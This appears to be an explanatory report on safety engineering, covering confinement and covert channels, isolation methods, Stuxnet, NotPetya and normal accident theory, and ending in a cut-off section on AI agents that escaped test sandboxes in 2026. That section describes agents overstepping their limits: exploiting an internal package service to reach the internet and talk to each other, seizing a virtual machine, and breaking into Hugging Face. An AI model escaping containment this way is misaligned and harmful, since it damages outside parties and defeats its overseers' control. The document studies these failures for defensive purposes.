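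Published reports miss cases for several reasons. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found every earlier list incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Reviewers also exclude some of the cases they find. In a literature search covering 2011 to 2020, *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* left out infections in veterinary settings, poorly described incidents and infections found only by a later blood test. These exclusions are reasonable for studying causes, but they lower the total. Mild infections are the easiest to miss, since a worker with a fever may blame a cold.

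The most harmful outbreaks that may have come from laboratories are also among the hardest to classify. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 closely resembled one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic is still disputed. Counting either event as an escape would barely change the number of escapes but would greatly increase the estimate of the harm they have caused.

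The worldwide count attributed 69.3% of incidents to procedural errors by laboratory staff, which fits the pattern in the nuclear failure records. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause of an infection often remains unknown, so the percentage deserves some caution. "Procedural error" can also hide what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor training or a badly written procedure. NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) covers these more directly, with questions about the dates of relevant training, any departures from procedures or the approved containment level, and any equipment failures. It uses job titles in place of names, which may make staff more willing to report.

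### GovAI's case for biosafety

Policy on AI and biology has concentrated on people who might use AI to build a weapon. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that accidents need more attention. They point out that laboratory accidents are a well-documented source of harm in both ordinary research and illicit weapons programmes. They expect AI to let more people do more advanced biological work, which would increase the number of accidents even if the risk per experiment stayed the same.

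There is particular concern about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little safety training or equipment. These groups may also lack the specialists and committees that review a university's risk assessments.

GovAI recommends four first steps:

- Developers of AI models with high-risk biological capabilities should require proof of biosafety standards before granting access.
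- A central registry should collect incidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors should check biosafety before they commit money.
- "Self-driving" laboratories, in which software and robots run experiments, should have physical containment standards and set conditions for stopping work until someone reviews it.

The accident record clearly supports the claim that accidents persist. The claim that AI will make them more common is a forecast, and existing counts are too incomplete to test it well. A registry would help most to complete those counts, if people report to it. Checks by insurers and funders would miss hobbyists who have neither, and access rules would miss anyone using a model that is free to download. GovAI's proposals would therefore probably work best for organisations that already have some oversight, and less well for the gray zone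 that worries GovAI most.

Biosafety measures deal mainly with accidents, while biosecurity measures aim to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. GovAI argues that the two overlap, since tracking dangerous samples and limiting access to them reduces both risks. But it treats biosafety as a foundation for targeted security measures, not a replacement for them. For example, inward airflow keeps spores from drifting out through a crack but doesn't prevent an employee from taking a vial out of the lab.

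## How does computer security contain an intelligent attacker?

Computer security engineers build barriers against people who are trying to get past them. An attacker can study a barrier, try it thousands of times and keep any progress each try brings, so a failure rate that holds for accidents can be badly misleading about attacks. Engineers have responded by limiting what each program can reach and, more recently, by planning for attackers who get in anyway.

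### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a barrier fails once in 10,000 random attempts. The chance that it holds through 10,000 independent attempts is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is therefore

**1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63**

or 63%. If a fault in a plant tests the barrier once a year, it takes 10,000 years to reach that figure. A program that makes one attempt a second gets there in under three hours.

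This calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and someone who tries them at random, repeats included, has a 63% chance of opening it within 10,000 tries. Someone who avoids repeats is certain to open it by then, and needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, 40 tries are enough.

A software flaw also usually produces the same result each time the same input arrives, so an attacker who finds one input that works can keep using it. A failure rate of one in 10,000 describes ordinary inputs, but attackers also try others.

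An attacker who learns also makes it wrong to multiply the failure rates of successive barriers, as safety engineers do for accidents. Suppose three barriers each stop 99 attempts out of 100. An accident has to pass all three at once, which happens once in a million attempts. But an attacker who gets past one barrier can often stay there and work on the next, so getting past all three takes about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 attempts on average. If one stolen password opens all three, the attacker needs about 100 attempts.

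Designers can recover some of the lost protection by making failed attempts costly. A bank card that locks after three wrong PINs leaves a random guesser a chance of only 3 in 10,000. Detection works in a similar way. If each attempt on the original barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of alerting staff, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of getting through before that happens is about

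**0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.01**

or 1%. Without detection, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. The 1% figure no longer applies if the attacker can buy a copy of the same software and practise on it at home, where nobody is watching.

### The confinement problem

Suppose a company wants to run a borrowed program on its payroll data without letting the program's owner see the data. Lampson (1973) named this task in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and tried to list the ways such a program could leak data. It could store the data and return it the next time its owner ran the program, write a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the bill for its services. Most subtly, it could vary how heavily it used the computer, and another program could detect the changes in speed.

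Lampson called a route of this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. Even a very slow covert channel can do harm. At one bit per second, a program would need just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key, which might protect years of records. The victim would probably not notice. Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike the wrong answers from a program that does its job badly.

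Total isolation would solve the problem. Lampson defined it as forbidding a confined program to call any other program, and judged it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed a weaker rule that lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it.

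To deserve that trust, the operating system has to block every channel. Lampson argued that this was possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in even a moderately complex system. As a less demanding alternative, he suggested limiting how much information a covert channel could carry. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws of 2018 support his doubt, because they were covert channels inside the processor, which most operating system designers had trusted.

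Lampson was concerned with information getting out. A program also needs a route out to delete files or send commands outside its environment, so anyone containing it has the same difficulty of listing every route.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published the best-known set of rules for building secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles, which could apply to the computers at the chlorine works as follows:

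| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective parts small and simple | The valve controller runs only the code that the valve needs |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | A new account opens nothing until a manager adds permissions |
| Complete mediation | Check every request | The controller checks permission for each command, as well as at login |
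| Open design | Do not rely on keeping the design secret | Security depends on passwords, which staff can change after a leak |
| Separation of privilege | Require two separate approvals | Two managers must agree before anyone turns off the gas alarm |
| Least privilege | Give each program or person only the access that its task needs | The payroll program cannot send commands to the valve |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | The office and the valve controller use separate servers |
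| Psychological acceptability | Make the secure way easy | Logging in is quick, so staff do not share accounts |

Least privilege is especially useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. If an attacker takes over the payroll program, the damage depends on what that program can reach, whatever flaw let the attacker in. In the risk formula, least privilege lowers the consequence of a failure without anyone having to predict how it will happen. Least common mechanism reduces common-cause failures, because the failure of a server that two departments share affects both.

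*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that the principles of least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Simplicity has probably fared worse because customers pay for features, and each feature adds code.

That complexity does the most harm in the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for any of the protection to hold. It normally includes the kernel. The seL4 team found about one defect in every 54 lines of its new kernel. A mature kernel has far fewer per line, but general-purpose kernels run to tens of millions of lines. At a hundredth of seL4's original rate, 30 million lines would contain about 5,500 defects. An attacker needs only one exploitable defect, though many of the 5,500 would be useless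 for an attack.

### Processes, containers, virtual machines and air gaps

Methods of isolating a program differ mainly in how much the program still shares with the host, the computer that runs it.

Isolating programs as separate processes takes the fewest computing resources. The operating system gives each running program its own memory, so one program cannot simply overwrite another's, but programs started by the same person can usually open the same files and use the same network connection. A container also has its own files and network settings, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. An air gap means that a system has no network connection to the outside.

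| Isolation | What it still shares | Cost of that sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The kernel, and usually files and network access | A hijacked program can misuse everything its user can reach |
| Container | The kernel | One kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | A hypervisor flaw can expose every virtual machine, and processor timing can leak data |
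| Air gap | People, removable media, suppliers and the building | Anything that people carry in or out can cross it |

Suppose a company runs 50 customers' programs on one machine. If it puts them in 50 containers, a single flaw in the kernel they share can expose all 50. If it uses 50 virtual machines, each with its own kernel, the same flaw gives an attacker control of only one, and reaching the others requires a separate flaw in the hypervisor. A hypervisor also does less than a full kernel, so it can have fewer places for an attacker to find a flaw. But virtual machines use more memory and usually take longer to start.

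The settings of an isolation system matter as much as the type of isolation. Programs need data, updates and often a network connection to be useful, so administrators make exceptions to the isolation to provide them. If a virtual machine holds the password to a company's cloud account, an attacker inside it can delete the company's files without escaping the machine. Developers of AI agents face the same conflict between isolation and usefulness, and some of their sandboxes failed to contain agents in 2026.

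### Stuxnet and the limits of air gaps

The best-known attack on an air-gapped site used Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, designed it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, but contractors regularly visited with their own equipment. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes the German security consultant Ralph Langner, who explained that the attackers infected the contractors' mobile devices and USB sticks. The contractors, who were much easier to attack than the plant, eventually carried these devices inside and connected them to its systems.

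The air gap therefore failed at a crossing that the plant needed for installing software and repairing machines. Banning all visitors and storage devices would have stopped that work too.

Stuxnet also shows how an attacker can choose which barrier to defeat. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) explains that Iran's centrifuges were unreliable, so the Natanz plant relied on a protection system that could isolate a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. An early version of Stuxnet targeted that system. An analyst estimating accident risk would multiply the chance of a dangerous pressure rise by the chance that the protection system happened to be broken at the time, but an attacker can cause both at once. Langner warns that the damage at Natanz is unclear, partly because outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

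Langner is right that an air gap would not have stopped Stuxnet, and he regards the emphasis on air gaps after the attack as a sign that people had misunderstood it. But later evidence suggests that air gaps do restrict attackers. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known toolsets for attacking air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to move data across the gap. Defenders who know the likely route can guard it, for example by removing USB ports where nobody needs them and cleaning every drive before use. The review covers only toolsets that somebody detected, so attackers may also have used other routes undetected.

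Controlling what crosses an air gap is still hard. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that one espionage group used USB drives to steal data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times. Air gaps also make systems inconvenient to update, and ESET warns that attackers exploit outdated systems behind them.

### Assuming that an attacker is already inside

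For many years, companies protected their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall filtered traffic between the network and the outside to keep intruders out, while computers inside largely trusted one another. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with this approach. A company with remote staff, cloud services and several offices no longer has a single edge to defend. And once attackers get through, they can move unhindered from one machine to the next.

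*Zero Trust Architecture* is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) main guidance on "zero trust", a set of principles for designing networks on the assumption that an attacker is already present. Security engineers often call this assumption "assume breach". Zero trust applies least privilege and complete mediation to a whole company. Being inside the company's building or network does not give a user or device access. The system checks the user's identity and the condition of their device before it opens a connection to a file or service, and grants access only to those who need it.

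John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust", but the idea is older. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, had publicised the weakness of relying on one defence around a large network. Adoption has been gradual, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and edge defences for some time. NIST later worked with 24 outside collaborators to build examples of zero trust from commercially available products.

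Segmentation, a related measure, divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, much as watertight doors divide a ship. If 10,000 computers share one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to reach all the others. If the network is split into 20 equal segments, the intruder can at first try to reach only the computers in one segment of 500, and has to pass another barrier to reach more.

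Zero trust concentrates trust in the system that decides who gets access. An attacker who controls that system does not need to defeat the barriers that rely on it. Rose and colleagues list subversion of this decision process and stolen credentials among the threats to zero trust.

### NotPetya at Maersk

In many company networks, servers called domain controllers control who may use which computer. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) calls them the backbone of any network a company runs on its own premises. In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its domain controllers in a few minutes.

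The cause was NotPetya, malicious software that American intelligence attributed to Russia. Its makers spread it through updates to a Ukrainian tax program that Maersk used in Odessa. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how it spread from there to Maersk offices and ports around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was destruction. Seventeen of the company's 76 port terminals stopped working. Maersk was not a specific target, so for the company the attack was closer to an accident, but the software still moved through every gap it could reach.

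The network had little segmentation, a weakness James Reason would have called a latent condition. IT managers had warned about it, and staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but the redesign did not count towards the managers' performance pay and nobody carried it out.

Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) that the company had installed the update that closed one of NotPetya's routes, but that NotPetya had several others. An administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the Odessa server the day before the attack, and NotPetya gained that access. It then infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

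Staff could not respond that quickly. Disconnecting the global network took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours according to a later talk by Banks, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Even two hours is 17 times as long as the attack took.

Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if nobody at Maersk had held permanent administrator rights. He had previously worked at a payments company where staff had to request such rights for a limited period. He was promoting this approach, so his guess may be biased, but the mechanism is plausible because NotPetya could not have used access that nobody held that day.

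Maersk later installed software that detects suspicious activity on a computer and automatically disconnects that computer. Banks said that a related attack in 2018 infected only one employee's computer, in Russia. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and Banks acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical. Software that can disconnect any computer in a company can also do damage, as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did in 2024.

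### Why the backups failed and one server survived

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, set up so that the working ones could restore any that failed. But they were connected to one another and ran similar software, so the same attack could reach and destroy them all. If their failures had been independent, the chance of losing all 150 would have been less than 1 in 10⁴⁵, even if each server had a one in two chance of failing.

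Maersk had backups of most of its other servers, but Banks said that the index to those backups was on an infected machine, and without a domain controller the company had no easy way to recover its data. NotPetya attacked Windows machines, so Maersk's mainframes and Linux servers were unharmed. Diversity therefore saved some systems, but Maersk had no substitute for its domain controllers that ran on a different operating system.

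One domain controller, probably in Lagos, Nigeria, survived because a power cut had disconnected it from the network. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana, but Banks, who ran the recovery, and Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of security the following year, both place it in Lagos. Staff flew the server's hard drive to Europe and rebuilt the directory of users and computers from it. Banks estimated that the drive saved as much as four weeks.

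Powell says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019) that recovering the directory still took nine days and that companies should aim for 24 hours. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk took 10 days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and nearly two months to recover fully. Published estimates of the cost range from $250 million to $700 million, and the highest estimate excludes lost revenue.

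The power cut had, by chance, the same effect as keeping an offline backup. A connected copy protects well against a broken disk because it is up to date and ready to take over, but an attacker can reach it in the same way as the original. If changes are copied automatically, deletions are copied too. For this reason, Banks said that a company must assume an attack will hit any backup attached to its network, and he described disconnecting copies in a weekly rotation.

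With a weekly rotation, a company can lose up to a week of work, or more if the latest copy is faulty. The company also has to check that it can restore the copies. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell calls for "a regime to ensure offline backups work". If the attacker was inside for months before anyone noticed, recent copies may also contain the malicious software, so the company needs older ones too.

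Offline backups help an organization recover destroyed data, as when Maersk rebuilt its directory from one hard drive, but they don't prevent the leaks that concerned Lampson or make a stolen file secret again.

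## Can added safeguards make a system less safe?

Linked failures limit how much a new safeguard can help, and a safeguard can also cause accidents. At the chlorine works, a second valve adds a joint that can leak, and a new alarm gives the operators another signal that they could misread. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s over whether such side effects can be managed or place a basic limit on safety.

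### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island accident and published it in a 1984 book. In a later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he says that two properties together make a system prone to accidents that nobody can foresee.

One property is interactive complexity: parts can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Many chemical plants use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can show up as a strange reading in the other. An assembly line is "linear" because a breakdown in the middle has no surprising effect further along. The other property is tight coupling, which means there is little slack. Steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and operators have few substitutes for a failed part. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex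 but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or put off a bad decision.

In a system with both properties, several small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he considers it "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, though it may be very rare. He counts four failures at Three Mile Island and says operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Most accidents are simpler component failures, which he thinks people could prevent.

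A safeguard adds parts, and each part can interact with all the others. Adding two single-part safeguards to a ten-part system increases the number of parts by a fifth but the number of pairs by nearly half, from 45 to 66. Most pairs never matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. Perrow concludes that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

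### How redundancy backfires

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

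Common-mode error includes the ordinary linked failures that the beta-factor model describes, but Sagan was also concerned that any new guard might secretly work for the thieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders try to steal nuclear material once in ten years, that each guard independently misses them one time in ten, and that each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping a theft from inside. With n guards, the expected number of thefts per year is about

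**0.1 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.0001 × n**

| Guards | Thefts by outsiders | Thefts with inside help | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | almost none | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the beta-factor model, extra backups eventually stop helping, but in this example extra guards eventually lead to more thefts, because any single guard can let thieves in. Ten guards result in two and a half times as many thefts as three.

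Social shirking means that people do less when they expect others to act. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the first one's identification. According to Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, the second pilot could not see clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. If a careful checker working alone misses 10% of errors, two checkers will together miss more than that when each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 0.1.

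Overcompensation means running a system harder because it seems safe. With β at 0.1, a second chlorine valve makes a failure to shut about nine times rarer. If the owner believes the improvement is a hundredfold and raises the pressure until pipes break twenty times as often, chlorine escapes about twice as often as it did with one valve. Something similar happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Its booster joints had two rubber seals, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the second seal had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe.

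In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. This support is modest because the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about guards. The real cases show that each mechanism can occur, but not how often it outweighs the benefit of the backup.

### The loose plate at Fermi 1

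Fermi 1 was a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. Liquid sodium entered at the bottom, and a cone-shaped guide turned it upwards into the core. Late in construction, the builders covered the guide with plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. If the coolant flow stopped completely and the core melted, the plates would protect the guide while it spread out the falling fuel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, spreading the fuel would make it less likely to gather into a mass that could restart the chain reaction.

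Two of the six plates came loose. In June 1966 workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than they expected, and by August the excess was 40 to 47%. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that they swapped fuel assemblies to even out the temperatures and did not look for the cause. On 5 October they raised the power, and two assemblies partly melted. Later calculations and experiments indicated that a plate had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to them.

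Finding the second loose plate took more than two years. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969) describes it as bent and flattened, with a broad surface that made it a more likely cause of the blockage than the plate workers had already removed. The operators took out the remaining plates and did not replace them, because engineers had by then decided that the accident they were meant to protect against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible. The plates had therefore made the reactor less safe.

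The operators also added new safeguards. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists guards at the inlets of fuel assemblies and equipment to detect malfunctions, and concludes that the reactor could restart without undue risk to the public. Touran (2022) notes that most later reactors of this type have had inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose plate cannot easily cover. This makes the inlet itself more robust without adding a device.

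Fermi 1 is good evidence that a safeguard can cause the kind of accident it is meant to limit, but weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. The staff had about four months of warning in which to investigate, and the fault was a badly fastened plate. Perrow's theory explains why nobody expected the interaction, but better inspection would probably have found the fault.

### The CrowdStrike update

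On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, software that detects attacks on computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Communications of the ACM reports that, as a result, hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes and some American emergency call centres had outages lasting several hours.

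Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where it can monitor the whole machine and block malicious programs early, but where an error can also crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first, every rule accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July did require it, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

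CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mistake. It ran automated tests and a stress test, and had already released several rules of this type without trouble. The tests and earlier rules all used a wildcard in the 21st field, so none of them exposed the fault. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. Windows certification did not catch the mistake either, because it covered Falcon with the rules that existed at the time, and CrowdStrike could send out new rules without changing the certified code.

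The company did not release these rules in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to BTW Media's *CrowdStrike and the accountability chain behind the Falcon outage*. By then, many machines were stuck in a restart loop, and staff often had to repair them by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online ten days later.

Morris and colleagues call the outage a normal accident in Perrow's sense. It fits his idea of tight coupling well because one company could change millions of machines almost at once and could not undo the damage remotely. It fits interactive complexity less well because a single test with a real value in the 21st field would have revealed the fault, and Perrow usually classes such avoidable mistakes as component failures. An article for the computing association USENIX raises the question of whether CrowdStrike's engineers had the time and specialist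 help for such testing. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* attributes the outage to market incentives, which reward companies for making things work and give them little reason to plan for failure.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and begun releasing rules in stages. If it had stopped after a first stage covering 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. However, customers in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks. Microsoft is also changing Windows so that security products can run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says this should make unexpected problems less disruptive and recovery easier. CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that much work remained before a strong security product could work without any kernel access.

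None of this shows that the customers would have been safer without Falcon, because nobody has a count of the attacks it stopped to compare with the 8.5 million crashes.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their main examples were US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this safety record to constant training, learning from near misses, shared safety goals, and deference to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. They also saw redundancy as a strength. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft.

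This work answers Perrow's doubt that an organisation could have both central and local control. He argued that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for debate, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can understand a strange fault. Aircraft carriers have a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

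Dulac and colleagues reply that this sailor's choice is simple and can only go in the safe direction. In a more complex system, a sensible local decision can be disastrous when combined with other people's. They also deny that these organisations were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay flights or send them elsewhere. It is also easier to put safety first in an exercise with no more urgent purpose than in a chemical company, which has to sell chemicals.

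These are strong objections to copying carrier practices in a chemical plant, but Perrow concedes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes loosened it. If organisations can create slack, the danger he describes is partly under their control.

### STAMP

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, thinks both schools rely on too narrow a view of accidents. They see an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers try to break with better parts, backups or barriers. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control.

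An analyst using STAMP starts with constraints that must always hold, such as "no chlorine flows into a broken pipe", and identifies who or what enforces each one, from the valve's software to the plant's managers and the regulator. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on some picture of the system's state. The analyst then looks for ways a command could be missing, wrong or late, or the picture could be false. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had a false picture of the relief valve's state.

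Accidents can happen even when every part works. In 1999, the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during descent and produced a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and investigators concluded that it had probably shut off the engines too early. A backup computer with software written to the same specification would have done the same.

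Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. The ranking seems too sweeping, since voting greatly reduced failures in Leveson's own experiment. They also criticise Perrow for considering no engineering remedy except redundancy, but he too recommends simpler, more loosely coupled designs. The main difference is that Leveson thinks such redesign can usually make a dangerous system acceptable, while Perrow thinks society should abandon some systems.

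### Why the dispute is hard to settle

Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow says a system accident will happen eventually but gives no rate, so a long clean record does not refute him. Roberts identified high-reliability organisations partly by their clean records, so an organisation that has a disaster can drop out of the group. Researchers also tend to judge complexity and coupling after they know what happened. Perrow describes such hindsight in West Virginia, where inspectors declared a chemical plant very safe shortly before a toxic leak and called it an accident waiting to happen shortly afterwards.

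The best evidence for Perrow comes from two attempts to test his normal accident theory. Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. But none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion, which supporters of high-reliability theory can count in their favour. A 1999 study of oil refineries by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker measured complexity and coupling directly and, according to Perrow, supported his theory. Measuring both properties before counting accidents is the right approach, though results from refineries may not hold in other industries.

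Other evidence is less favourable to Perrow. He admits that Chernobyl, Challenger, the toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes, so his theory does not explain several of the worst disasters of its time. He also acknowledges that computer failures at the start of the year 2000 stayed isolated, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Around the same time, he forecast that growing air travel would guarantee catastrophic crashes every month. Fatal airliner crashes instead became rarer over the next two decades, despite much more traffic.

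The evidence supports Perrow's description of how safeguards cause trouble better than his claim that serious accidents are inevitable.

### When another layer helps

A new layer reduces the number of accidents if it prevents more than it causes. Suppose that dangerous events happen f times a year, that the existing barriers all fail with probability P, and that the new layer would stop a share s of the events that get through. If the layer itself causes a similar accident a times a year, it helps when

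**f × P × s > a**

The safer a system already is, the fewer accidents a new layer can prevent, while the layer's own risks stay the same. If a chlorine pipe breaks once in ten years and its one valve fails one time in 100, chlorine escapes about once in 1,000 years. A layer that stops 90% of those escapes prevents 0.0009 a year, so it is worth adding if it causes an escape less often than about once in 1,100 years. If the plant already has enough barriers that they all fail only one time in 100,000, the same layer helps only if it causes an escape less often than about once in 1.1 million years, and no test could show that.

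If the accidents differ in size, the two sides of the formula should be weighted by severity. A sprinkler that sometimes floods an office is worthwhile if it prevents fatal fires. The zirconium plates at Fermi 1 could have been worth some risk of a small blockage if they had protected against a real risk of a full meltdown, but f for a complete loss of flow turned out to be zero.

A safeguard is more likely to help if it can fail without disabling what it protects. In this respect, a gas detector that only samples the air is safer than a device inside the pipe, and antivirus software is safer outside the kernel than inside it. Engineers can also limit any damage a safeguard causes by introducing it gradually, watching for odd readings and keeping a way to remove it.

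Layers that depend on people need a different check, because the people may change their behaviour. A second inspector helps only if each inspector is still responsible for a complete inspection, and a second valve helps only if the owner does not respond by raising the pressure or putting off repairs. The owner could avoid much of this problem by storing half as much chlorine. That limits how much gas any leak can release, including one nobody has thought of, and adds no new part that can fail.

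## What failed when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

AI developers test new models for dangerous skills before releasing them. In a cybersecurity test, an agent has to break into a target computer that the testers have set up. The testers usually switch off the model's normal safeguards to measure its full ability, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection. In 2026, several developers and testers discovered that agents in such tests had attacked real people and companies.

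An accident investigator would first ask whether any barriers were in place to contain the agents. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agents broke through barriers. In other tests, someone had left internet access open by mistake, and in one the testers had allowed it on purpose. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on cybersecurity and legal technology, warns against confusing sandbox escapes with cases where agents exceed the scope of a task.

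### The package service at OpenAI

The largest incident came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August 2026. Each agent worked in its own container and should not have been able to reach the internet or any other agent. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal service to fetch them. The service was partly a safety measure, since it meant no container had to contact a public site directly.

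The package service needed an internet connection to do its job, and agents found flaws that let them use that connection for other purposes. Like the contractors' visits to Natanz, the connection was a gap in the isolation that the work required. The agents also used the service to communicate with one another, because they all had access to it and, at first, shared one login. The same software was therefore supposed to keep agents off the internet and separate from each other, and it failed to do either. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice to share as little as possible between users was meant to prevent this kind of weakness.

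On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI had several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
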